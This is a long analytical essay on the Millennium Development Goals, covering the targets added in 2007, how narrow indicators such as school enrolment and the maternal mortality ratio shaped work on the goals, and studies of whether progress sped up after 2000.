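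According to Crossette (2005), in *The Millennium Development Goals And Reproductive Health*, the negotiations went badly. Women's organisations, the International Planned Parenthood Federation, the World Bank and a few governments wanted to strengthen the goals, but most governments and UN officials would not discuss whether the list had gaps. Canada, supported by the Netherlands, Panama and Sweden, tried and failed to get the word "rights" into the passage on reproductive health. At the end of August the American ambassador, John Bolton, asked for several hundred changes to the draft, including the removal of every reference to the MDGs. The State Department eased the dispute within days, and the references stayed.

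The leaders did promise universal access to reproductive health by 2015, in one sub-paragraph of a 38-page document. Hardly anyone seems to have read this as a change to the list. Crossette concluded in December that the General Assembly was no longer a force for reproductive rights. The anti-abortion group C-Fam also announced, in *UN General Assembly Already Rejects New UNFPA Report*, that the Assembly had rejected including reproductive health in the goals.

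Both were wrong. In September 2006 Kofi Annan recommended turning four of the summit's commitments into targets, including that one. A group of statisticians agreed on the indicators by March 2007, and the Secretary-General's report to the Assembly that year included the new list. According to the United Nations' *Indicators for monitoring the Millennium Development Goals* (2007), governments "took note" of the report, which in UN language means neither approval nor objection.

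Writers date the change differently because it took several steps. Yamin and Boulanger (2013), in *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers*, date the reproductive health target to 2005 and its indicators to 2007, while McArthur (2016), in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*, dates the new targets to 2006.

Yamin and Boulanger credit the reproductive health target to lobbying by UNFPA and others, against strong opposition from the Bush White House. *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals* adds that the religious alliance behind the original omission had fallen apart. Crossette's account suggests that the wording may also have been just weak enough to get through, since it promised access to services but did not mention rights. Bolton did not contest the summit's support for the Cairo agreement, and only issued a statement denying that it created any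 right to abortion.

The other three targets were easier to add. The summit's sentence on HIV treatment closely followed a promise G8 leaders had made at Gleneagles two months earlier. "Decent work" was the International Labour Organization's phrase and main cause. Governments had already agreed in 2002, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, to slow the loss of species and habitats by 2010.

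The four targets added in 2007 raised the total from 18 to only 21 because, as McArthur explains, just three of them were new. For the fourth, the UN took an existing target on work for young people, widened it to cover everybody and moved it from Goal 8 to Goal 1.

The reproductive health target came about six years after the International Women's Health Coalition's alert in 2001, and the biodiversity target came five years after the 2002 agreement. The delay for HIV treatment is harder to measure, but the Global Fund and PEPFAR were both operating by 2003, four years before it became a target. Work for adults over 24 was missing from the targets for six years, though it is unclear who first complained.

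These delays used up much of the time available. The HIV and biodiversity targets both had a deadline of 2010, so they joined the list with three years left. The reproductive health target had eight years, and the employment target had no deadline.

There was also little new money. In its 2007 progress report, the United Nations complained that aid had not grown significantly since 2004, and declared, "The world wants no new promises."

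### Family planning after 2007

Aid for family planning was low and erratic before the revision and rose quickly afterward. The best yearly figures come from *Donor funding for family planning* (Grollman, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2018), which used a database of the payments that donors report to the OECD. Donors label each payment by purpose, but the family planning label misses spending on contraceptives and advice within broader projects. Reviewers had therefore gone through the records from every sector by hand and sorted the relevant ones into 27 kinds of activity. They found over $700 million more for 2003–2013 than the donors' label had captured.

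| Year | Family planning aid (millions, 2013 prices) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | $402 |
| 2004 | $137 |
| 2005 | $360 |
| 2006–2007 | about $300 a year |
| 2008 | $452 |
| 2012 | $748 |
| 2013 | $886 |

The estimates are probably low, since some projects that the reviewers classed as maternal or reproductive health will also have supplied contraceptives. They include the Gates Foundation's funding but leave out most other private donors. UNFPA's figures draw on more sources and are higher, but they show the same trend, rising from $498 million in 2003 to $1,173 million in 2012 in the same prices.

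Aid for family planning therefore roughly tripled in the six years after the UN changed the list. Although the timing fits, it is hard to credit the new target with much of the increase, because family planning received a fairly steady 4 to 6 per cent of all aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health both before and after 2007. Donors were giving more to the whole field. If the target had changed their priorities, family planning's share should have grown.

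American politics is a serious rival explanation for the rise in aid. The United States supplied 70 per cent of the money over the period, and *U.S. Funding for International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, attributes the swings in American funding largely to domestic arguments about family planning and abortion. Barack Obama lifted the Mexico City policy in January 2009, when much of the rise was still to come. But aid had already risen by about half in 2008, so the change of president cannot explain the whole rise.

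Another check uses one of the new indicators, unmet need, which is the share of women who want to avoid pregnancy but are not using contraception. If donors had started to follow this indicator, aid should have moved towards the countries where unmet need was highest. Grollman and colleagues found that the share of aid going to the worst-off countries, which together held a fifth of all unmet need, doubled from about 18 per cent in 2003 to 36 per cent in 2008, then barely moved, reaching 37 per cent in 2013. Most of that shift probably came too early for the indicator to have caused it. The share going to the countries with the lowest unmet need fell later, from 17 per cent in 2008 to 2 per cent in 2013, so the indicator may have had some influence there.

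The effect of the London Summit on Family Planning is easier to assess because the summit came so late, in July 2012. Donors pledged $2.6 billion, including $800 million over eight years from Britain and an extra $560 million by 2020 from the Gates Foundation, according to Yamin and Boulanger. Aid rose by 18 per cent between 2012 and 2013, and Grollman and colleagues say only that this may partly be an early effect of the summit. Even if the summit caused the whole increase, that was $138 million, just under a quarter of the rise since 2006–2007. The summit could have mattered more in later years, as donors paid out what they had pledged. The target could also have helped to bring the summit about, but we can't tell from the spending figures whether it did.

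Funding rose, but the world did not get close to the target. Yamin and Boulanger call it one of the most underfunded targets on the list, and only East Asia had met it or was expected to. In middle and western Africa, unmet need was nearly the same in 2010 as in 1990. The Cairo plan had assumed that donors would be giving $6.2 billion a year to family planning by 2010, about seven times what they gave in 2013.

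The figures for later years come from a separate series that KFF started after the London summit. They aren't comparable with Grollman and colleagues' figures, partly because KFF counts what the US Congress set aside instead of what was paid out. *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2024* (Wexler, Kates and Lief, 2025) puts the peak at $1.58 billion in 2019 and the 2024 total at $1.36 billion. The total then fell by 43 per cent to $775 million in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 2012, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* (2026).

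Nearly all of that drop came from the United States. EconoTimes' *Global Family-Planning Aid Fell 43% as U.S. Support Slumped in 2025* (2026) reports that the country gave $580 million in 2024 and $24 million in 2025. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about $780 million from other donors in 2024 and $750 million in 2025. Things will probably get worse, since PMNCH's *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026) cites a projected 54 per cent fall in reproductive health aid, the steepest of any area of health aid it covers. Universal access to reproductive health has been an official target throughout these years.

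### HIV treatment

HIV treatment was the clearest success among the four targets, and the one that depended least on being listed. In poorer countries, the number of people taking antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus, grew from under a million in 2003 to more than ten million by 2015. By 2010 the European Commission was citing longer survival through wider treatment as one reason the number of people living with HIV was still rising, to 33.4 million, even though new infections were falling.

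The target was very ambitious. At the summit, leaders had promised to come "as close as possible" to universal access by 2010. The officials who turned this promise into a target dropped the qualification and asked for treatment "for all those who need it". When the deadline came, about half of those people were on treatment.

When the target was added in 2007, HIV funding was already about five times its 2002 level, and the Global Fund, PEPFAR and the movement behind them were well established. The target can't have created the two funds, but it may have helped them defend their budgets.

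Donor governments cut HIV funding by a quarter in 2025, from $8.3 billion to $6.2 billion. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026) describes this as the largest yearly fall since the global response began to expand. The United States was again the main cause.

### Employment and biodiversity

The other two additions made little visible difference. The employment target was "full and productive employment and decent work for all", and the UN gave it four indicators: growth in output per worker, the share of people with jobs, the share of workers living on less than a dollar a day, and the share who work for themselves or their families. The third indicator largely repeats the poverty target, so it would improve whenever poverty fell, even if nobody did anything about jobs. The share of the world's adults with a job was slightly lower in 2015 than in 2007.

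The timing of the employment target was also unlucky, because the financial crisis began a year after the UN added it. Growth in developing countries fell from 8.1 per cent in 2007 to 1.2 per cent in 2009, according to the European Commission. No target could have offset that fall, so the employment figures are weak evidence of whether governments tried. Few of the national strategies that Fukuda-Parr reviewed had planned for decent work before the crisis.

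The biodiversity target was a "significant reduction" in the rate of loss by 2010, but it did not define "significant". The UN tracked the share of land and sea under protection and the share of species at risk of extinction. A government can improve the first by declaring more areas protected, but the second is much harder to change in three years. Governments missed the 2010 target. A 2014 review by Lomazzi, Borisch and Laaser, *The Millennium Development Goals*, found that most activity under the goals had gone to maternal and child health and infectious disease, with less attention to the environment.

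### Why the additions fared so differently

In 2010 a commission that the medical journal *The Lancet* had asked to review the goals concluded that adding targets late had generally not worked very well. It blamed the complexity of the new targets and their indicators, weak ownership, or both. A target has ownership when an institution treats it as its own job and answers for it.

This was an early judgment, made three years after the revision and before most of the rise in family planning aid. It fits employment and biodiversity well. Unlike those two targets, HIV treatment had a single indicator, which counted people receiving a drug, and two large funds whose work was to pay for the drug.

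| Addition | Time to deadline | Support in 2007 | Indicators | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 3 years | Two large funds and a worldwide movement | 1 | Treatment spread quickly, but missed the deadline |
| Reproductive health | 8 years | A UN agency, women's groups and some donors, with the White House opposed | 4 | Family planning aid tripled by 2013, but most regions missed the target |
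| Employment | No date | A UN agency, but no large fund | 4 | Little change |
| Biodiversity | 3 years | A treaty, but no fund on the scale of those for HIV | 2 | Governments missed the target |

Time before the deadline does not explain the differences, because HIV treatment and biodiversity had the same three years, and neither does having an indicator, because all four targets had at least one. It may matter more whether money can buy what the indicator counts. A donor can buy antiretroviral drugs or contraceptives and see the indicator improve, but cannot buy full employment. The most obvious difference, though, is that HIV treatment already had a rich funder and a determined constituency, and reproductive health had weaker versions of both.

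An earlier, smaller addition supports the same conclusion. At a summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments promised to halve the share of people without basic sanitation, and the UN attached this to the existing target on safe water. Governments then had thirteen years to meet a target that had a simple indicator and required things money can buy. But sanitation had no equivalent of PEPFAR, and the European Commission reported in 2010 that, at the current pace, the world would miss the target by more than 700 million people.

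Four cases are far too few to establish any of this, and a fifth hardly helps. At least four explanations are possible, and two of them, having a funder and having a constituency, always occur together, so nobody can tell which one matters. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since one is an amount of aid, another a number of patients and another an employment rate. As with HIV in 2001, causes with powerful supporters were more likely to get onto the list and would probably have attracted money anyway. HIV treatment would probably have spread about as fast if the UN had never changed the list.

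## How narrow indicators shaped work on the listed goals

Even when a goal was on the list, work on it could narrow to the part that its indicator measured. Much of the evidence for this comes from the Power of Numbers project, whose findings Fukuda-Parr and colleagues published in 2013 and 2014. Sixteen scholars and practitioners wrote its 11 case studies, each on one goal or target.

Every study addressed the same six questions: where the goal came from, what politics shaped it, how it changed policy priorities, how it changed the way people thought about the problem, what effects the chosen indicators had, and which other indicators the UN could have used. The studies traced effects on international policy and used individual countries only as examples. They assessed the goals against human rights and human development criteria, so they examined whether the goals promoted equality and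 gave people a say in decisions, as well as whether lives improved.

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues describe two ways an indicator changes what governments do. The first is through incentives. Outsiders use the indicator to praise or shame a government, which then works on whatever it measures. The second is a "knowledge effect", in which people come to treat the indicator as the definition of the thing it measures. If officials start to think that gender equality means equal numbers of girls and boys in school, they will neglect other aspects of gender equality even when nobody rewards them for doing so.

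### Enrolment without learning

Jomtien's wider Education for All agenda, which governments renewed at Dakar in April 2000, included measurable learning among its aims. Goal 2 of the MDGs kept only primary schooling from that agenda. Its indicators were the share of children enrolled, the share of first-year pupils who reach the last year, and the literacy rate among people aged 15 to 24.

*Education targets, indicators and a post-2015 development agenda* (Unterhalter, 2013) links the choice of enrolment as an indicator to what UN agencies could already count. Schools keep registers, so enrolment figures were available almost everywhere. UNICEF also had survey data on attendance. Because the list used enrolment instead, a child who signed up and then stopped coming could still count as a pupil. A regional test of what children learned had existed in southern and eastern Africa since 1995,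 but Unterhalter suggests that officials may have thought such tests too untried for a worldwide list.

Schools often receive a grant for each pupil on the register, which rewards them for enrolling children but not for teaching them. Limits on teachers' pay, often imposed by the IMF, made the problem worse by leaving large classes with poorly trained teachers.

Enrolment rose, and the number of children out of primary school fell from 108 million in 1999 to 61 million in 2011. In low-income countries, the share of pupils who stayed to the last year rose from 71 to 78 per cent between 1999 and 2009. Brookings observed in *Equitable Learning Is the True Intent of the Education MDGs* (2010) that education looked like one of the more successful goals when judged by its own indicators. The list does not account for all of this progress, since Brookings (2016) also credits governments that abolished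 school fees.

Learning results were much less impressive. In 2012 a Senegalese project called Jangandoo tested children in 526 households. Among those in poor living conditions, 87.8 per cent failed, as did 76.2 per cent of those in good conditions. *The Education Millenium Development Goal Beyond 2015* also reports that too many children were finishing primary school without basic literacy or numeracy.

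Unterhalter's claim that the indicators gave no information about what children learned is slightly overstated, because literacy was one of them. But the literacy figure reflected changes in learning very slowly. A child who was eight in 2005 and learned nothing that year would not be counted in it until 2012, at age 15.

But poor results do not prove that the goal made teaching worse. Suppose that 60 children in 100 go to school and half of them learn to read. Enrolment then rises to 90, and only 6 of the 30 newcomers learn to read, because they are poorer and start further behind. The share of pupils who can read has dropped from 50 to 40 per cent (36 of 90), but six more children can read and nobody is worse off. To show harm, researchers would need evidence that children who would have been in school anyway learned less than before, and a single round of tests in Senegal can't provide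 it.

Unterhalter's evidence on inequality has a similar problem. In Ghana, people aged 17 to 22 in 2008 averaged 7.9 years of schooling, but the poorest fifth averaged 4.2. Unterhalter presents this age group as the MDG generation, but they were already between 10 and 15 when the list came out.

The agenda had also begun to shrink before 2001. In a 1998 paper that Unterhalter cites, Rosa Torres listed ten ways Education for All had narrowed since Jomtien. For example, it had narrowed from education to schooling, and from universal basic education to universal access to primary school. The World Bank had concluded that primary schooling gave the best return on investment, and other donors followed it. The goal probably entrenched a narrow view of education that donors already held.

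Three World Bank economists, Filmer, Hasan and Pritchett, proposed replacing the completion target with a Millennium Learning Goal. Unterhalter suggests counting how many of the children who start school later pass an exam at the end of primary or lower secondary school. Unterhalter concedes that teachers would then teach to the test and that schools might hold weak pupils back, although this would lower the score because the measure counts everyone who started.

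### Maternal deaths

The main indicator for maternal health, the maternal mortality ratio, tracked something that plainly matters, but many of the countries with the most maternal deaths could not measure it. Few of them register births and deaths reliably, so researchers estimate the ratio with statistical models. Yamin and Boulanger cite Afghanistan as an example, using estimates that Hogan and colleagues published in 2010.

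| Year | Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,640 | 632–3,527 |
| 1990 | 1,261 | 491–1,703 |
| 2000 | 1,957 | 729–4,356 |
| 2008 | 1,575 | 594–3,396 |

The ranges overlap so much that nobody can say whether the ratio rose or fell. Worldwide estimates also varied widely. Those made in 2007 suggested very little progress since 1990, while the UN's 2012 estimate put the fall at 47 per cent by 2010. International organisations nevertheless used the ratio to rate governments as "on track" or not.

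The UN chose the second indicator, births with a skilled health worker present, partly because it was easy to measure. Public health specialists widely agree that preventing maternal deaths takes family planning, skilled attendants, emergency obstetric care, and a way to get women to that care. Of these, the list covered only skilled attendants until 2007. A government could raise its figure for attended births by posting midwives to villages with no hospital within reach. Yamin and Boulanger think the two indicators may have encouraged such narrow programmes, and the evidence warrants their caution.

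Fukuda-Parr and colleagues describe a clearer distortion in statistical work. Because the target was a ratio that few countries could calculate, money went into increasingly elaborate modelling of poor data. Meanwhile, many countries made little progress on the record systems that their health ministries needed for planning.

The budget evidence is weaker. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report that donors overwhelmingly funded separate programmes, such as vaccination and birth attendance, at the expense of national health systems. Yet Yamin and Boulanger's own figures show aid for maternal, newborn and child health growing from $2.5 billion in 2000 to $4.0 billion in 2009. General support for the health sector grew far faster over the same period, from $144 million to $1.2 billion, though it remained much smaller.

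Politics also narrowed the work. Unsafe abortion causes an estimated 13 to 18 per cent of maternal deaths, but programmes often left it out. American funding rules would have discouraged work on abortion whichever indicators the UN chose.

Better measures already existed in 2001. In 1997, three UN agencies had jointly issued guidelines for assessing the availability, use and quality of obstetric services. Yamin and Boulanger prefer such measures because officials can collect them often, break them down by region and income, and use them to see whether a policy is working.

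### Hunger as a shortage of calories

At the 1996 World Food Summit, governments made 7 commitments with 27 objectives, covering small farms, safety nets and the position of women as well as food supply. They also promised to halve the number of hungry people. The MDG target was to halve the proportion instead, which is easier when populations are growing. If a country's population grows by 40 per cent, halving the proportion reduces the number of hungry people by only 30 per cent.

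The two indicators were the share of young children who are underweight and the share of people who get too few calories. Both mostly reflect how much people eat and do little to track poor nutrition or sudden jumps in food prices.

The calorie figure also depended heavily on how the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculated it. According to *How We Count Hunger Matters*, the FAO reported in 2010 that the number of hungry people had risen by 150 million since 2005–2007 and passed a billion in 2009. In a 2012 report, it changed its methods and recalculated the figures back to 1990, and the trend became a steady fall. The FAO also said in that report that the target would be within reach if economic growth recovered, according to Small Planet Institute's *Hunger* (2013).

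Other measures of child nutrition are less encouraging than the one on the list. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues counted how many countries in sub-Saharan Africa improved and how many got worse between 1990 and about 2012.

| Measure | Countries improved | Countries worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for age (on the list) | 36 | 8 |
| Height for age (stunting) | 29 | 12 |
| Weight for height (wasting) | 26 | 17 |

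Narrowing would produce this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence of it, because the counts start eleven years before the list came out and weight for age partly reflects the other two measures. A child can be underweight from being short or from being thin.

Fukuda-Parr and Orr (2014), in *The MDG Hunger Target and the Competing Frameworks of Food Security*, argue that the target did little to raise support for ending hunger but did change how agencies thought about it. In their account, agencies came to see hunger as a shortfall in consumption that technology could fix quickly, and lost interest in wages, small farms and social transfers. This is an especially clear case of the knowledge effect, because there was hardly any new money to act as an incentive.

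A target too weak to attract money also seems unlikely to have changed everybody's mind. As evidence of the new approach, Fukuda-Parr and colleagues list 11 large Gates Foundation grants for farming and nutrition, worth $764 million. Most of the money went to seeds, fertiliser and fortified food, but about a fifth went to helping small farmers and rural businesses sell or earn more, which is close to what Fukuda-Parr and Orr say agencies had dropped. The foundation's money came from software, so it may also have favoured technology already.

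### Gender equality as parity in school

In 1995, governments in Beijing agreed on a platform for women's equality with 12 areas of concern, including poverty, violence, the economy and political power. UN Women's *The Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action at 30* (2025) confirms that number. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues write that the platform had 13 points and that Goal 3 sidelined all but one of them, but a case study from their own project, Sen and Mukherjee's *No Empowerment without Rights, No Rights without Politics* (2013), also counts 12 areas. It divides them into 42 sub-themes and finds that the MDGs covered 10, directly or indirectly. That is a small share, but it includes more than one part of the platform.

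The only target under Goal 3 was to close the gap between girls and boys in school. Sen and Mukherjee show that this gap can be a poor measure of equality. In the Caribbean, girls did better than boys at school, but women did not get better access to jobs or political office. Norway, Germany and the United States have no gap in schooling, yet many women there have suffered violence from a partner. LSE's *Gender equality, the MDGs and the SDGs* (2015) adds that some extremely repressive patriarchal regimes met the target.

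These examples strongly suggest that parity in school is a poor measure of equality, but spending is better evidence of whether measuring parity drew effort away from other things. Sen and Mukherjee report that funding for gender equality rose, but that the money went to projects in sectors that the MDGs emphasised, where gender was a secondary concern. Projects with equality as their main aim got very little, and women's organisations found it harder to get money. Unterhalter similarly finds that, within education, action on violence against girls in and around schools lagged behind work on enrolment.

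Goal 3 also had indicators for women's share of seats in parliament and of paid jobs outside farming, but no target for either. By 2015 progress on both was so slow that UN Women expected parity in parliaments to take another 50 years and equality in the economy another 80.

### A hundred million slum dwellers

The slum target was to improve the lives of at least 100 million slum dwellers by 2020. That was roughly 11 per cent of the 900 million or so slum dwellers that UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, had counted by 2003. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues put the target at about 5 per cent of the people concerned, but that figure is correct only as a share of the two billion people whom forecasters expected to join the cities of developing countries between 2000 and 2020.

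The target of helping 100 million slum dwellers came from an initiative called Cities without Slums. The initiative had also aimed to prevent new slums from forming, but the drafters of the target dropped that aim. In Global Urban Development Magazine, a task force proposed new wording that would require "adequate alternatives to new slum formation". Anna Tibaijuka, the head of UN-Habitat, warned that while governments were helping 100 million people, more than 500 million others would be drawn into slums (UN News, *UN proposes raising number escaping slums annually to 30 million*).

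Governments then passed the slum target about ten years early. According to Parsons's *Who Cares About Urban Poverty*, UN-Habitat's 2010/2011 report counted 227 million people who had left slum conditions since 2000. A government that cared only about the target could have stopped working on slums at that point.

Michael Cohen, who studied slums for the project, argues that the target reduced the problems of cities to housing and toilets, leaving out jobs, economic growth and climate change. Fukuda-Parr writes in an article for ECDPM that the target also gave governments a reason to bulldoze slums. The incentive is plausible, but the article does not name a city where it had this effect.

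### Measles and the search for available data

Goal 4 was to cut deaths among children under five by two thirds. One of its three indicators was the share of children immunised against measles, which caused only about 4 per cent of these deaths. A country could therefore vaccinate every child and do nothing about the other 96 per cent. The 4 per cent figure somewhat understates the value of the vaccine, because years of vaccination had already reduced measles deaths when it was measured. Elisa Diaz-Martinez and Elizabeth Gibbons, who wrote the project's study of child mortality, suspect that officials chose the indicator because measles is easy to vaccinate against.

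Malcolm Langford and Inga Winkler, who studied the water target, object to the drafters' rule that a target needed robust statistics. Governments tend not to collect figures on things they neglect, so the rule will keep those things off the list. For example, according to Unterhalter, donors gave secondary and higher education almost no aid for a decade and invested much less in gathering data on them.

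Langford and Winkler would list outcomes that can't yet be measured and use the list to get the data collected. The example of maternal mortality partly supports their view. Listing it led to an unprecedented amount of research on measuring it. But most of that research produced models, and good registers of births and deaths remained scarce, so listing an outcome before anyone can measure it also risks drawing effort into modelling instead of data collection.

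### How much the case studies prove

The project found that some targets attracted far more support than others. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call HIV treatment a spectacular success and describe the effects on water, sanitation, education, child survival and maternal mortality as ambiguous. The "poor cousins" among the targets, such as employment, made little difference. The project also found that every goal and target diverted attention from other important objectives.

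This unanimous result is a little suspicious, given how the project was designed. The project chose its cases by goal, so each one is about something on the list. It had no comparison group, such as similar problems that the UN left off the list or countries that ignored the goals. It also compared each goal with a broad agenda from the 1990s, and any short list would look like a loss by that standard. The HIV study found the most positive effect on campaigning, and in that case governments had no earlier agreed agenda for the target to narrow.

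The studies also contain evidence that the broad agendas were faltering before the MDGs. Yamin and Boulanger write that governments found the Cairo and Beijing agendas hard to put into practice, partly because they came with little guidance. Unterhalter reports that Jomtien failed to live up to its promise. Without the MDGs, governments might have continued to neglect most of what they had promised at those conferences.

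Defenders of the project can reply that some narrowing is visible without a comparison group. A school that receives money for each name on its register clearly has a financial incentive to enrol pupils, and a plan for slums that consists of houses and toilets is clearly narrow. This is a good reply where there is a particular payment or plan to examine, as in education and, to a lesser extent, slums. It helps much less with the claim that the list changed how people think.

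The list's simplicity is usually defended as having made agreement possible, but it was more useful for getting people to remember the goals and donors to act on them. Governments could also agree on long documents. In 1995, 189 of them adopted the Beijing platform, which covered 12 areas. In a passage that Fukuda-Parr quotes, the economist Charles Kenny says of the goals that "we are still talking about them twelve years later" because they were simple, consensual, numerical and time-bound.

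A list has to leave things out, but simplicity does not justify a poor indicator. "Every child can read by the end of primary school" is as short as "every child finishes primary school". The second was preferred in 2001 because the UN had worldwide figures for it.

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call targets a valuable but "limited and blunt tool". They would keep short numerical goals for publicity and monitoring, and give programme designers a broader set of aims, including some that nobody can count. Keeping the two separate is difficult, and the UN had already failed to do so by 2005.

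## Whether listed outcomes sped up and omitted ones fell behind

The Millennium Development Goals could have harmed omitted outcomes by displacement only if they moved money or effort. Evidence that listed outcomes improved faster after 2000 therefore helps critics of the goals as well as defenders. It doesn't prove displacement, because new money could have sped up the listed outcomes without taking anything from the others. Slow progress on listed outcomes wouldn't rule out displacement either, because a government could have moved nurses or teachers to a listed goal without improving it and still left an omitted outcome worse off.

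### Progress compared with earlier trends

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, compared progress before and after 2000 in 154 developing countries. For each outcome, they calculated where a country would have been in 2015 if it had kept improving at its pace from before the list existed, a path they call "business as usual". For child and maternal deaths, they used two earlier paces, the averages for 1990–2000 and 1996–2001. The 1996–2001 pace is usually harder to beat, because progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s.

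The table gives average yearly progress, as a percentage fall for deaths and in percentage points for everything else. Every country counts equally, whatever its size.

| Outcome | Low-income, 1990–2000 | Low-income, 2000–2015 | Middle-income, 1990–2000 | Middle-income, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | 2.01% | 4.34% | 3.40% | 3.56% |
| Maternal mortality | 2.10% | 3.35% | 3.18% | 2.85% |
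| Primary completion | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Undernourishment | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Safe water | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Sanitation | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Progress in low-income countries sped up on every row of the table, but by very different amounts. Child mortality fell more than twice as fast after 2000, and primary completion rose more than three times as fast. Progress on water and sanitation sped up by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which adds up to 1.5 points over fifteen years. In middle-income countries, progress clearly sped up only on undernourishment.

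HIV treatment also grew very quickly, but there was almost nothing before 2000 to compare it with. In 2000, only seven developing countries were treating more than 5 per cent of people with HIV.

The world was already on its way to the safe water target before it met it, though the UN celebrated this as an early success. If the pace of the 1990s had continued, about 99 million more people would have had safe water in 2015, mostly in China and India. Progress on hunger sped up in the average country, but it slowed in China, India and several other populous countries, leaving between 100 and 169 million more people undernourished than if the earlier trend had continued. The pace changed little for forests and protected land. Water and sanitation are unlikely to have drawn much effort away from other areas, since their share of aid fell and their progress barely changed.

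McArthur and Rasmussen (2018), in the final version of *Change of pace*, estimate that faster progress saved between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They also estimate that at least 74 million more children finished primary school than would have if earlier trends had continued. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* breaks down the lives saved into 9.7 to 18.7 million children, 7.7 million people with HIV, about 3.2 million with tuberculosis, and 400,000 to 657,000 mothers.

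The figures for HIV and tuberculosis are weaker evidence of acceleration than the rest. In the 2017 version, the HIV figure is the UN AIDS programme's estimate of deaths that treatment prevented, and the tuberculosis figure is based on the assumption that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2001 level. Neither is based on a comparison with a trend from before the list, and together they make up more than half of the lower total. The tuberculosis figure may still be too low, since deaths in many countries seem to have been rising.

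The range for children is wide because the result depends heavily on which earlier years are used for comparison. In low-income countries, child mortality fell by 2.0 per cent a year over the 1990s, 3.2 per cent a year in 1996–2001 and 4.3 per cent a year after 2001. About half of the acceleration therefore happened before the list could have had much effect. In sub-Saharan Africa the three figures are 1.2, 2.1 and 4.1 per cent, so only about a third of the acceleration came that early.

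McArthur had a stake in the answer. The 2017 paper discloses that from early 2002 McArthur managed the UN's Millennium Project, which planned how to achieve the goals. But the paper reports many failures, uses official figures that anyone can check, and states that it does not test whether the goals caused anything. McArthur's role matters more in the choice of what to count. For example, the paper measures progress on HIV by treatment, although the original target was about the spread of the virus.

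Cha (2017), in *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign*, used a similar method but claimed to measure the campaign's effect. Cha extended each country's trend from the 1990s and credited the campaign with any difference between that trend and the actual outcome. Egypt showed almost no difference, with 21 under-five deaths per 1,000 births in 2011, as the trend predicted. Senegal had 65, against a prediction of 124. For sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, Cha concluded that the campaign brought progress on maternal and child deaths forward by a little over four years.

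No countries went through the same years without the goals, so there was no real control group, although Cha calls the extended trend one. Cha's estimate of the campaign's effect therefore also includes the effects of debt relief, economic growth, cheaper drugs and everything else that changed after 2000. Still, the figures show that something changed in Africa, which makes it the best place to look for displacement.

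### When the acceleration began

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year between 1992 and 2008 in which progress on each of 19 of the list's indicators sped up or slowed down. The list cannot have caused an acceleration that began in 2000 or earlier. Friedman analyzed low-income countries and then a broader group of developing countries, each with and without the countries that most influenced the result.

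About half of the indicators never changed speed, and about a third, including infant and under-five mortality, sped up before 2001. Debt service was the only indicator that sped up in 2001 or later in all four versions of the analysis. Friedman suggests that the early accelerations may reflect the 1990s campaigns that supplied many of the targets.

McArthur and Rasmussen object that the year in which progress turns upward can be a misleading measure. Suppose progress slumps in the early 1990s, begins to recover in 1995, and by 2005 has settled at twice its old speed. Friedman's method would date the change to 1995 and attribute none of it to the list, even if the list had helped sustain the recovery. They add that Friedman lacked the data to test maternal mortality, undernourishment or primary completion. Friedman also measured HIV by the share of people infected, which treatment can raise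 by keeping infected people alive.

These are fair points, but the two studies disagree less than they seem to. McArthur and Rasmussen's own figures show child mortality falling faster by the late 1990s. Friedman accepts that the goals may have sustained earlier gains, prevented slowdowns, or sped up progress in some countries, such as those in sub-Saharan Africa. The list probably didn't start the fall in child deaths, and we can't tell from either study how much it helped afterwards.

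*How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged* (Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart, 2013) argues that countries should be judged by whether their progress sped up, not by whether they met the target. This greatly changes which countries look successful. *More Money or More Development* (Kenny and Sumner, 2011) gives examples from earlier work by Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein. The UN had classed Mexico as having achieved the child mortality target, although its progress had slowed since 2000. It classed Lesotho as "off track", although child mortality there had been rising in the 1990s and had since begun falling quickly.

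That earlier work found that child mortality had fallen faster after 2000 in only 32 per cent of countries. McArthur and Rasmussen's figure is 94 of 154 countries, or 61 per cent. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured the fall. Suppose a country cuts child deaths from 100 per 1,000 births to 60 in one decade and to 36 in the next. McArthur and Rasmussen measured the percentage change, which is 40 per cent in both decades, so they would say the pace held steady. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein measured the change in deaths per 1,000, which drops from 40 to 24, so they would call it a slowdown. The percentage seems fairer for deaths, because the last ones are usually the hardest to prevent. The UN also later revised its estimates of child deaths in the 2000s downwards, which made progress look faster.

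According to McArthur and Rasmussen, the 2013 study found that progress had sped up in most African countries on 16 of 25 indicators.

Kenny and Sumner asked whether countries were doing better than past trends would predict. They used data from about 1970 to 2000 to estimate how much a country at a given level usually improves in ten years, then compared that prediction with what had happened by 2008 or 2009. The averages here are weighted by population.

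| Outcome | Predicted | Actual | Countries doing better than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary completion | 76% | 81% | 68% |
| Girls in school relative to boys | 96% | 98% | 56% |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 54 | 51 | 51% |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 221 | 203 | 33% |

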